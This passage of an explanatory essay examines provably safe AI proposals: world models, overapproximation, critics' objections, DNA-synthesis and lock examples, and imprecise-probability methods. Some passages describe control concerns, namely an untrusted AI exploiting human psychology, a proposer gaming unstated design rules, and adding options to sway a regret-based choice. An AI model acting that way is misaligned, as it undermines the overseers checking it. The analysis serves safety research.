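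The drawback of this approach depends on the size of the set. Suppose each of the island's 100 households can draw up to 10 kilowatts, and the generators can supply 500. If people may switch on whatever they like, demand can reach 1,000 kilowatts and no controller can prevent a blackout, so the bound is vacuous. The modellers could instead assume that demand never exceeds 400 kilowatts, because nobody has ever recorded more. The proof would then work, but only if the islanders behaved as they always have, and a cold evening before a public holiday might push demand past the limit. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit problems that depend on what individual people do, unless averaging over many of them makes the total predictable. Averaging works well for kettle use but less well when the weather affects everyone at once.

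The islanders could also change the grid. A 4-kilowatt fuse in each house would limit total demand to 400 kilowatts, however much power people wanted. The model could then allow any human behaviour, and the proof would depend on fuses, which engineers understand. However, nobody could run an oven and a heater at the same time.

Finding the equivalent of a fuse for the human mind is harder. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to directly, because they might model and exploit human psychology. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. A model in which a person might do anything after reading a message is a sound overapproximation, but it is useless because every message would fail verification.

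Ammann's defence of the approach includes a way round this, which is to limit what the system can communicate. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the system can choose only whether to give it, and so has at most one bit of influence over the reader. A looser version would limit the number of bits without requiring a unique answer. Requiring a unique answer could work for finding the prime factors of a number, or the cheapest generator schedule under a fixed rule for ties. It does not work for essays, designs or advice, where many answers are acceptable. Shah had anticipated a restriction to tasks with provably unique answers, and asked what fraction of economically valuable work they make up. Nobody in the exchange gave an estimate, but the fraction is probably small.

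### Whether useful models are feasible

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the approach cannot work in the near term for the threats people worry about most. Biological weapons harm human bodies and disinformation harms human minds, so a model must include bodies and minds to cover the harm, and that requires starting data that nobody can collect. Dickson's example is a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, made by Google researchers and their colleagues. It took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand.

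Dickson also looked at what formal verification achieves today. NASA's engineers used it on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, and it gave them strong assurance about the logic of the computer's design but none about the landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson says no engineer has the kind of proof these proposals call for about the physical behaviour of a drone or a car.

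Ammann mainly replies that Dickson asks for more exactness than safety requires. A model can correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Only an exact forecast requires complete starting data. Ammann also mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and three simulated springs were a good enough substitute. This example supports using coarse models, but it doesn't show that they are sound, because the springs came with no proven limit on their error. Ammann would therefore add a runtime monitor to detect mismatches between the model and reality.

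Omohundro has a better example of how a proof can do without simulation. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys

m d²x/dt² = −kx.

Without friction, the total energy of a weight on a spring, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and the weight always stays within √(2E/k) of its resting point. Nobody has to calculate the path or know the exact starting state to prove this for all future time, because an upper limit on the energy is enough. The bound also holds with friction, which only removes energy. It fails if someone outside the model pushes the weight, so it still depends on what the modellers included.

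This answers Dickson's general claim that prediction requires complete simulation, but it does not supply a conserved quantity for an immune system or a crowd. A critic in the debate also doubted that any such shortcut exists for minds built from neural networks. Omohundro argues more broadly that engineers need not prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to prove things about. He cites bridges as a precedent, since engineers follow design rules and the bridges mostly stand. Another critic objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules don't mention, and an untrusted proposer might do that. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and he wants proofs that cover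 every action open to a defined class of attacker. That goal is reasonable, but it means engineers' existing models are not yet the sound models the approach needs.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software testing library, likes formal verification, and turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection to the approach, that the architecture moves the problem around without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. In a later exchange, Hatfield-Dodds also dismissed the claim that anyone could produce sound overapproximations that are not vacuous.

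Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Ammann points out that a world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, which partly answers the complaint about moving the problem. The model may also be much smaller than the system it constrains, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But Dalrymple and colleagues' reply doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model. It also treats all safety methods as if they needed equally strong assumptions. A tester who reports no failures in a million miles of driving relies on assumptions too, but claims much less than someone who offers a proof.

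They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must have one. This is less convincing, because the system only has to find one course of action that works, and it can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen after an action. A burglar who knows of one unlocked window can get into a house without knowing all the other ways in. The system's knowledge might also exist only in a form that no person can read.

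The critics' objections are therefore much weaker for systems that people design and can add fuses to, because the designers can often make a sound and useful model possible. The objections are stronger when the harm passes through biology or psychology that nobody designed. For those cases, the defenders have mostly offered reasons why a model might be possible and few examples of one.

### The example of DNA synthesis

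Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser, which makes DNA to order only with a proof of safety, has been a test case for both sides. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a similar example, in which the specification rejects any sequence that someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. The world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

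Dickson explained that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell of about two billion atoms, and they chose a specially simplified cell to make this possible. A human body has around 36 trillion cells.

Ammann's answer was a bound that doesn't require modelling a whole body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person. So one could model how each protein that the virus's genes code for interacts with each protein on the outer membrane of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect anyone. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, for example, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. That is a lot of difficult chemistry, but far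 less work than modelling 36 trillion cells. The bound is deliberately coarse, and Ammann acknowledges that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The example illustrates overapproximation well, but as stated it isn't sound, even for the narrow claim that a virus cannot infect people. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the surface of cells, which a model of bare proteins would omit. Herpesviruses use several proteins together to enter cells, so a check of one pair at a time could miss them. Surface proteins also differ from person to person, and a virus can mutate after the check. Modellers could add sugars, groups of proteins, human variation and likely mutations, but each addition makes the calculation larger and causes the check to reject more harmless sequences.

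The bound covers even less of the paper's specification, which is about harm to health in general. The cholera bacterium stays outside human cells and makes people ill through a toxin. A sequence that codes for a toxin can be dangerous without belonging to any virus. Dickson mentions that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's DNA. A virus that destroys wheat could cause a famine without infecting people. A virus must still enter cells to infect someone, but that is only one route to harm, so passing the check does not show that a sequence is safe to make.

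The check would also block too much. Ammann notes that binding to human cells is too broad a criterion because many medicines do it too. The proposal therefore adds a store of antibodies against each potential threat, a ban on sequences for which no antibody works, and constant monitoring of the environment for dangerous genes. Ammann says that this is beyond present abilities. It would also make safety depend on hospitals and laboratories responding in time, and the world model would have to include all of this.

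Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a machine that makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board, not one that works out which sequences are harmful. The board would keep a list of approved sequences and sign each one cryptographically, and the machine would make nothing without a valid signature. If someone tampered with the machine, it would erase its keys and stop working. The world model would then have to cover the machine's electronics, its chemistry and the ways an attacker might interfere with it, but not biology. People designed most of what the model would cover.

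This is by far the most feasible of the three proposals, and it also illustrates what Hatfield-Dodds means by moving the problem. The proof would show that the machine makes only sequences the board has approved, but people would still have to judge, outside the proof, whether those sequences are safe. That may be good enough for known dangers, since smallpox would not be on the list. But there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of only 100 letters, so nearly everything new would have to wait for the board, including a great deal of medical research. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, Hatfield-Dodds asked readers, as an exercise, to specify safety for a biology lab without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to alter wild populations genetically.

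The approved list also has a boundary problem. A buyer might order several short, harmless sequences from the list and join them in a test tube into a dangerous one, even though the machine had met its specification. To rule this out, the board would have to consider what people can build from everything on the list, so the problem would again involve biology. As Dickson points out, somebody would also have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it matches the one described in the proof.

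### A bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet on a much smaller case from Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called it a compact test of the whole approach, since it requires modeling both a physical object and the people attacking it. Goldhaber accepted in 2024, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

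Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a lock design formally verified to be impossible to pick mechanically, and someone has made at least three copies that match it. If both conditions are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each gives half of their stake to charity. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the attackers may study it beforehand.

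Even here, it was hard to say what counted as picking. People in the discussion asked whether using a custom-built device would count, for instance a false key with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker learns nothing by feeling the mechanism. Readers of Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) had a similar argument. One thought that any lock must reveal something measurable about its inner workings, and another thought that unpickable locks exist if the attacker's effort is limited. The maker of that lock does not seem to have offered a formal proof, so the lock's defeat has no bearing on the bet.

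Goldhaber did not concede, but he later put his chance of winning below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The first deadline is now less than four weeks away, and no verified lock appears to exist, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. That would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, because he also wins if nobody tries to build one.

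## Representing scientific uncertainty

Widening the range of every uncertain number keeps a world model sound, but it wastes what engineers know. The islanders may have ten years of service records for their generators but no data on how people will charge an electric ferry that arrives next spring. A model could assign probabilities to generator failures and none to the ferry's charging. But combining the two approaches in one mathematical framework is surprisingly hard, and the way a modeller expresses the same uncertainty can determine whether a controller passes verification.

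### Four sources of doubt

Suppose the islanders approve a controller for three hours at a time, and the specification limits the chance of a blackout in that period. The engineers have replaced their list of possible next states with hourly probabilities. A Normal grid becomes Stressed with probability p and otherwise stays Normal. A Stressed grid goes to Blackout with probability q, returns to Normal with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays Stressed. Nobody can restart the grid within the three hours, so a blackout lasts for the rest of the period.

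Even someone who knew p and q exactly could not predict the hour in which a generator would trip, because of chance in the system. Longer records do not remove that chance, but they do reduce parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of p and q.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations or causes are right. Under theory A, the generators fail independently, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.01. Under theory B, they share a dirty fuel line, so if one fails, another often does too, with p = 0.10 and q = 0.04. If neither theory includes the real cause, more data will help only if someone notices that both theories fit the data badly.

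The ferry example gives no basis for assigning probabilities, because there are no past ferries to count and no accepted theory of the owner's habits. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. They call uncertainty that people can express in probabilities Bayesian uncertainty.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the difference between known and unknown probabilities with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on green, and rather on red than on blue. No single set of probabilities justifies both preferences, because red has probability 1/3, so green and blue would each need less than 1/3, yet together they make up 2/3. The preferences are still reasonable for someone who wants to know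 the odds before betting.

### One grid, four answers

The grid can reach a blackout within three hours in three ways. It can go straight from Normal to Stressed to Blackout, with probability pq. It can stay Normal for an hour first, with probability (1 − p)pq, or spend an extra hour Stressed, with probability p(0.5 − q)q. The total is

pq(2.5 − p − q).

The engineers agree that p lies between 0.05 and 0.10 and q between 0.01 and 0.04. They can write this down in at least four ways.

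| What the engineers write down | Chance of a blackout within three hours | Limit of 0.005 | Limit of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution, with p = 0.075 and q = 0.025 | 0.0045 | Pass | Pass |
| A mixture, half theory A and half theory B | 0.0053 | Fail | Pass |
| A credal set, with every p and q in the ranges | 0.0012 to 0.0094 | Fail | Fail |
| Nondeterminism, with only a list of possible next states | No bound below 1 | Fail | Fail |

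The first row uses the midpoint of each range and leaves out the uncertainty about p and q. The mixture averages the two theories' results, 0.0012 and 0.0094. It gives a higher result than the midpoints do because theory B makes stress both more frequent and more dangerous, and using the midpoints leaves out that combination.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Because the engineers don't know which distribution is right, they report the lowest and highest chance of a blackout in the set, and a safety proof has to hold for the highest. A nondeterministic model assigns no probabilities to the possible outcomes, so the only bound it gives here is that the chance of a blackout is between 0 and 1.

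The island is the same in every row. With a limit of 0.005, only the engineers who used the midpoint may switch the controller on, but with 0.006, those who used the mixture may too.

The mixture's answer also depends on weights that the engineers may have made up. With a limit of 0.005, the controller passes if theory B has a weight of 45% and fails at 50%. Until there is enough data to correct the weights, the verdict depends on a difference that few experts could defend. The average also may not describe the island. The chance of a blackout in every such period is 0.0094 if the fuel line is dirty and 0.0012 if it is clean. The figure of 0.0053 would be right on average for a regulator with many islands, half of them with dirty lines, but it is less useful to people who live on one of those islands.

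### The worst case, hour by hour

For three hours, a formula is enough. For a larger model or a longer period, a verifier would work backwards from the end. Let N(k) and S(k) be the worst-case chances of a blackout within k hours from Normal and from Stressed. With no time left, both are 0. For each extra hour,

N(k+1) = the largest value of (1 − p)N(k) + pS(k), over all p in its range,

S(k+1) = the largest value of q + 0.5N(k) + (0.5 − q)S(k), over all q in its range.

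Stressed is never safer than Normal, so the worst p is always 0.10. Blackout is worse than staying Stressed, so the worst q is always 0.04.

| Hours left | Worst case from Normal | Worst case from Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 | 0.04 + 0.46 × 0.04 = 0.0584 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.0584 = 0.00944 | (not needed) |

If a controller can choose between commands, the recursion computes the worst case for each command and selects the one whose worst case is lowest. Models of this kind are called interval Markov decision processes. Liell-Cock and Staton give the example of a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, where each move has a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9. Its chance of arriving after two moves is therefore between 0.36 and 0.81.

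The recursion allows p and q to change every hour, even though the real values may be fixed. This makes no difference on the island, because the worst values are the same each hour, but it can in other systems. Suppose a machine is damaged only if exactly one of its two switches trips, and each trips independently with the same unknown probability. If that probability is fixed, the risk of damage is at most 50%, reached when the probability is one half. A recursion that picks a new probability for the second switch gives 100%, because it can use 1 for the first switch and 0 for the second. This bound is still sound, but it is twice as high as it needs to be.

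### Why ARIA wants both kinds in one framework

A blackout often involves both kinds of uncertainty, for example when a generator trips (a matter of chance) while the ferry is charging (an open question). If separate programs handled the probabilities and the open questions, neither could calculate the combined risk. Dalrymple therefore asked the programme's theorists for a framework that covers Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", a monad being a mathematical rule for chaining uncertain steps.

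In a call for theorists, Dalrymple argues that probability alone lacks sufficient "epistemological humility", so a model should define a whole class of probability models. Correctness then means that the chance of harm stays below society's limit in every model in the class. Dalrymple describes credal sets as an elegant baseline for this, and also asks for partiality, which covers processes that may never produce a result.

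Dalrymple objects to the alternative of giving every open question a probability and using ordinary statistics throughout, because many sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one. In the island example, one engineer could spread probability evenly over the ranges for p and q and get a 0.0045 chance of a blackout. Another could describe the same ranges as one stress for every 10 to 20 normal hours and one blackout for every 25 to 100 stressed hours, spread probability evenly over those figures, and get 0.0031. Both would say they had assumed nothing, but with a limit of 0.004 they would reach opposite verdicts.

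### Why probability and nondeterminism combine badly

The difficulty in combining them is deciding what an unknown may depend on. Suppose the island has a protective switch, and nobody recorded whether the factory set it to "sensitive" or "slow". Half of all days are sunny and half are cloudy. A sensitive switch causes a blackout on 0.8% of sunny days and never on cloudy ones, while a slow switch causes one on 0.8% of cloudy days and never on sunny ones.

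The chance of a blackout on a given day is half of 0.008, or 0.004, under either switch setting, so the controller meets the limit of 0.005 even though the setting is uncertain. But a program that picks the worst setting after the weather is known will pick "sensitive" on sunny days and "slow" on cloudy ones. It then calculates a chance of 0.008 and rejects the controller, because it treats the switch as if its setting changed with the weather.

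A modeller could avoid this mistake by hand in a small model. In a large one, the rules for chaining steps have to prevent it automatically, and the usual rules do not. The rule for nondeterminism takes everything reachable from any of the possible states, while the rule for probability takes a weighted average. The standard way to merge two such rules needs a distributive law, which here would turn a distribution over sets of outcomes into a set of distributions over outcomes. This law must leave pure chance and pure nondeterminism unchanged, and it must give the same result whether the outcomes are relabelled before or after it is applied.

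*Don't Try This at Home* (Zwart and Marsden, 2018) presents a proof, credited to Gordon Plotkin, that no such distributive law exists. The proof uses a fair coin toss where the outcome is a or b after heads and c or d after tails, with no probabilities within either pair. It assumes, for contradiction, that a distributive law turns this into some set of distributions.

1. Relabel c as a, and d as b. Both sides of the coin now lead to "a or b", so the coin is irrelevant and the answer must be "certainly a, or certainly b". Each distribution in the original set must therefore have had all its weight on a and c, or all of it on b and d.
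2. Relabel c as b, and d as a, instead. By the same reasoning, each distribution must have had all its weight on a and d, or all of it on b and c.
3. Only a distribution that makes a single outcome certain meets both conditions.
4. Now relabel b as a, and d as c. Heads gives a and tails gives c, so nothing is open and the answer must be an even chance of a and c. But relabelling a certain outcome can never produce an even chance, so the supposed law contradicts itself.

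Zwart and Marsden also rule out a law in the opposite direction. Dahlqvist and Neves (2018), in *Compositional semantics for new paradigms*, prove the stronger result that plain sets of distributions cannot form a monad by any method. Jacobs (2021), in *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets*, concludes that there is "no semantically clean way" to combine the two kinds of computation.

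Researchers have found ways around this, but each has a limitation. Jacobs shows that the law does exist for multisets, which record how often each item occurs, but an engineer listing the possible settings of a switch has no use for counting one of them twice. Aristote (2025), in *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad*, studies laws that meet only some of the usual conditions. The proof does not apply to credal sets because they are convex, and they do form a monad. With credal sets, however, the order of the steps can change the answer, as it did with the switch. That is a serious drawback if one team models the weather and another the switches, because the result might depend on whose part runs first.

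### Giving each unknown a name

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, traced the problem to two rules that programmers normally take for granted. Under the first, two steps can swap places if neither uses the other's result. Under the second, a step at the start of both branches of an if-then-else can move in front of it. In the island example, these rules let someone move the unknown setting past the weather and into both branches, "sunny" and "cloudy". The program then requests the setting in two places, and nothing marks them as the same switch. The rules also let the two requests move back out as separate unknowns, so a series of harmless-looking steps turns a model with one switch into a model with two.

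Their repair is to give each unknown a name. If both branches ask for "harbour switch", they get the same answer, and the chance of a blackout is 0.004. If one asks for "harbour switch" and the other for "hill switch", the settings can differ, and the chance lies anywhere between 0 and 0.008. Mathematically, a model with a set A of named yes-or-no unknowns and a set X of outcomes is a function

2^A → D(X),

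where 2^A contains every way of answering the unknowns and D(X) contains the probability distributions over outcomes. With three unknowns, this is a list of eight ordinary probability models. The credal set consists of those eight and all their blends.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that both rules now hold, and that the resulting bounds are never looser than those from chaining credal sets without names. They also prove that the names carry no unnecessary information, since treating any more models as equal would either break one of the two rules or confuse models with different credal sets. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, have since developed a complete set of diagrammatic reasoning rules for a variant of the scheme. Diagrams may suit engineers better than code.

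The scheme depends on people knowing which unknowns are the same. Two teams might describe one switch under two names, which would make the bound too cautious. If they used one name for two different switches, the bound could be too low, and the proof would not guarantee safety. Separate names are therefore the safer default. Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 Haskell library encourages separate names. If a programmer joins two parts that use the same name, the program will not compile until someone changes one of the names.

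A quantity like the island's p does not quite fit the scheme, because each named unknown is a single draw from an urn with unknown contents. A modeller can reuse one draw every hour or make a separate draw each hour, but cannot specify independent hourly outcomes that share the same unknown probability. For the damaged machine's two switches, a single draw means that both trip or neither does, which gives a risk of zero, while separate draws give a limit of 100%. The correct limit is 50%, so a careful modeller has to use separate draws and accept the looser bound.

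Exact answers also take a lot of computation. The library finds them by trying every combination of extreme values, which takes 2^k runs for k unknowns, or about a billion runs for a grid with 30. The problem belongs to a class that computer scientists regard as intractable, so no shortcut will remove this growth in general. A faster method passes ranges through the calculation in a single run, but its bounds are sound but loose, for the same reason as in Omohundro's x − x example. The library can also search for the worst case by repeatedly adjusting the unknowns to make the result worse. This search can stop at a case that only looks like the worst, so it can help engineers find problems but can't support a safety proof.

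In *noDice*, Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) built a related language without names. Liell-Cock and Staton say it has the best algorithms so far but lacks some of the rules that names restore.

Sometimes the calculation shows that an unknown does not matter. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host opens one of the two doors the contestant didn't pick, revealing a goat, and the contestant can then switch to the other. Textbooks assume that the host picks at random when both doors hide goats. Liell-Cock and Staton left that choice unspecified and still found that switching wins with probability exactly 2/3. If the same were true of the ferry's charging, the islanders could ignore that unknown.

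### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel came to credal sets through the theory of intelligent agents. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete theories of its surroundings and shifts weight between them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantee that it will learn to act well assumes that the true theory is on the list. This assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the real world, because the world is far bigger than the agent and contains it.

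Infra-Bayesianism aims for guarantees that hold even when no hypothesis fully describes the world. Each hypothesis is a kind of credal set that describes some regularities and leaves the rest open. The agent picks the course of action with the best worst-case expected result. If the world has the regularities in one of the hypotheses, the agent should eventually do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees, however everything else behaves.

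*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes an example of a very sparse hypothesis. For each state, it specifies one recommended action and predicts that the action's reward, plus a score for the next state, will average at least a certain level. It predicts nothing about any other action. On the island, such a hypothesis might be that discharging a Stressed grid keeps it in fairly good condition on average, with no prediction about charging. An engineer could defend that claim without understanding the whole grid.

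ARIA helped fund this work. Dalrymple noted that Kosoy's mathematical structure, developed entirely for AI safety, is almost the same as one that computer scientists had found independently while combining probability, nondeterminism and partiality. This is some reason to think the structure is natural. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports in its title an advantage in the worst case, which does not establish an advantage under typical conditions. Someone still has to propose the hypotheses, and a hypothesis offers no protection if the regularity it assumes fails in the real world.

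### Who sets the intervals

A credal set has a sharp boundary. On the island, q = 0.040 is possible and q = 0.041 is not, though no engineer believes the limit is that exact. Joseph Halpern, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Samantha Leung raise this objection in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), where they ask why anyone should be sure where the line between possible and impossible lies. If the true value of q is 0.05, the worst case rises from 0.0094 to about 0.012, and a proof that relied on the old range no longer holds.

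A single number is worse than a range, since it amounts to a range of zero width. Engineers can also base their ranges on data. If the grid has been through 74 stressed hours without a blackout, they can reject values of q above 0.04 with a 5% risk of error, assuming the hours are independent and alike.

However, the total risk has to include the risk that the range is wrong. Suppose engineers on many islands use this method, and the range turns out to be wrong on up to 5% of them. The proof puts no limit on the chance of a blackout on those islands, so the average over all the islands could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0094, or about 0.06. Most of that total would come from the risk of a wrong range. Cutting that risk to 0.1% takes 170 stressed hours and brings the total down to about 0.010. A certificate that gives the worst case but omits the risk of error in its ranges therefore overstates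 the guarantee.

### When caution blocks good controllers

The worst case can also be one that nobody believes in. Suppose instead that stress is rare but dangerous under one theory (p = 0.05, q = 0.04) and common but mild under the other (p = 0.10, q = 0.01). The chance of a blackout is 0.0048 under the first and 0.0024 under the second, so the controller meets a limit of 0.005 whichever theory is right. But engineers who keep only the ranges for p and q will combine the higher p with the higher q, get 0.0094 and reject the controller. A modeller can avoid this mistake by representing the choice of theory as one named variable that sets both p and q.

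Where the caution is genuine, engineers can use it to decide what to measure, which they could not do with a single average. In the original example, they could lower the worst case to 0.0048 by showing either that q is at most 0.02 or that p is at most 0.05.

If people reject a new controller, they keep the old one, which may be worse. An absolute limit on harm counts blackouts against the new controller even if they would have happened anyway. Dalrymple's sample specification counts only harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing, assuming the same values for the unknowns in both cases. This is a fairer test, but it requires the model to predict what would happen without the controller. A controller that leaves a dangerous grid as dangerous as before would also meet this specification.

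### Learning that widens the doubt

New information can widen a credal set instead of narrowing it, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose the chance of a storm tonight is exactly one half. The controller causes a blackout in 0.8% of storms and never in calm weather, so the blackout risk is 0.004, and the controller passes under a limit of 0.005. A lamp on the harbour wall is wired to light up either for storms or for calm, and nobody knows which.

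The lamp comes on. The usual way to update a credal set is to update each member separately. If w is the probability that the lamp signals storms, the chance of a storm is now w, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk of a blackout could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.008, so the controller fails and the verifier withdraws its approval. The same would have happened if the lamp had stayed off, so the islanders would do better not to look at it.

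One reply is to judge the whole plan in advance. The plan "use this controller whatever the lamp does" has a risk of exactly 0.004 however the lamp is wired, so the islanders can approve it and stick to it. Infra-Bayesianism builds this into its update rule, which keeps track of what the plan would have achieved if the observation had been different. This approach suits a verifier that approves a controller for a fixed period. It works less well if somebody later finds the wiring diagram and learns that the lamp does signal storms, because the islanders should then switch to a safer controller, and a good plan would have allowed for that. Watching the lamp for a few nights would also show whether it signals storms.

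### Regret as a middle way

Updating each member separately has another fault, which Halpern and Leung illustrate with a delivery robot. The robot was carrying 1,000 cupcakes when it fell down some stairs and broke either one or ten of them. The customer will accept one broken cake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cakes, or stop and check. The table gives the payoff of each choice and, in brackets, its regret, which is how far that payoff falls below the best available in the same situation.

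| Choice | One cake broken | Ten cakes broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 (0) | −10,000 (10,000) |
| Go back | 0 (10,000) | 0 (0) |
| Check | 5,001 (4,999) | −4,999 (4,999) |

With even odds, checking has the best average payoff, but at 51–49 the best choice becomes going back or continuing, depending on which way the odds shift. A robot that considers only each option's worst payoff goes back, while one that minimises its largest regret checks, which seems sensible.

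Now a passer-by reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. This is much more likely if only one cake broke (90%) than if ten did (about 35%). But updating each hypothesis separately keeps both in the set and favors neither, since ten broken cakes could still be among the other 900. The same would be true if the first 990 were intact.

Halpern and Leung therefore weight each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. The best hypothesis gets a weight of 1, and here the other gets 0.35/0.90, or about 0.39. The robot multiplies each regret by the weight and chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. That regret is now about 3,900 for continuing and still 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. With no evidence, the rule is the cautious one that minimises the largest regret. With enough evidence from a source that doesn't change over time, it becomes the ordinary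 rule of maximising the average payoff. That condition is doubtful on an island that keeps adding solar panels.

The ranking can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Halpern and Leung add a fourth option that doubles the stakes of continuing. With no report from the passer-by, the largest regret from checking rises to 14,999, while the largest regret from continuing stays at 10,000. Continuing now beats checking, although the new option is worse than both. This would be dangerous if an untrusted proposer supplied the options, because the proposer could change which one wins by adding another. Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the options used for comparison to differ from those on offer. The islanders could then set the comparison list themselves.

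Dalrymple wants the specification language to be able to express regret calculations alongside limits on probability. Regret compares the available options, so the option with the least regret may still be unacceptably dangerous if all of them are bad. The weights are not probabilities, so multiplying theory B's blackout risk by a weight of 0.39 would bring it under the limit of 0.005 without making the island safer. The islanders could reasonably use a regret rule to choose between controllers that have already passed the limit in the worst case.

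## Assembling a large model from parts

Each model of the island so far has used one kind of mathematics, but a real grid needs several. Voltage changes continuously, so engineers describe it with differential equations, which give the rate of change of each quantity. The battery's software switches between a few modes, such as charging, holding and locked after a fault, so programmers list its discrete states and the steps between them. If the island has one repair crew, a second broken generator has to wait until the crew has finished with the first, so a queue is the natural way to describe repairs.

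Engineers could translate everything into one of these languages, but this would cause problems. Dividing voltages into bands makes them discrete, but the number of combinations then becomes enormous, as it did with thirty substations. Treating the software as changing smoothly hides the jumps where many of its faults occur. Auditors would also lose the notation they know. In the 2024 call for theorists, Dalrymple cared more about keeping descriptions short than about how much computation they need.

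### A language for modelling languages

ARIA's answer is what it calls a "meta-ontology", a framework for writing ontologies. An ontology lists the kinds of things in the world, such as generators, cables and households, and the ways they can be related, such as one supplying power to another. One of Dalrymple's examples of a meta-ontology is ordinary differential equations, in which the modeller names some quantities and gives each a rate of change. The framework doesn't specify what the quantities describe.

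ARIA wants a more general framework that can express many existing modelling languages and combine models written in them. The 2024 call lists more than twenty kinds of model that the framework should ideally cover, including queues, differential equations, games with several players and large language models. Ammann argues that building in any single language would limit the applications too early.

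The programme hopes to assemble large models using category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects, the arrows between them, and what results from following one arrow after another. Ammann points out that electronic circuits, program structures and many scientific models are all diagrams in this sense, so one set of rules for joining diagrams might work for all of them. Her most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the common foundation for databases.

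Even when two models are written in a common language, people still have to do the hardest part of joining them. An epidemic model might count infections once a day, while a power grid model tracks kilowatts every second. Someone who understands both has to write down how one affects the other. Software can check that the units match, but not whether the connection is right.

### Three ways to join models

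Modelling Dalrymple's lockdown and its effect on the island's demand for electricity would take all three kinds of composition in the call.

The epidemic model needs two regimes, open and lockdown, because people mix differently in each. The modeller writes a separate model for each regime and specifies when the island can move between them. These moves can be random, or the modeller can leave them undetermined.

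The grid and the households operate at the same time and connect at the electricity meters. Their models share an interface, where the power the grid delivers must equal the power the households draw. The combined model contains only the pairs of grid and household behaviours that meet this condition.

Finally, the epidemic model's output sets a parameter of the household model. During a lockdown, more people are at home at midday, so the range of possible demand shifts upwards. This connection runs one way. If a long blackout could also close the clinic and spread the infection, the modellers would need a second connection in the other direction. Without it, the combined model would be wrong even if both parts were right.

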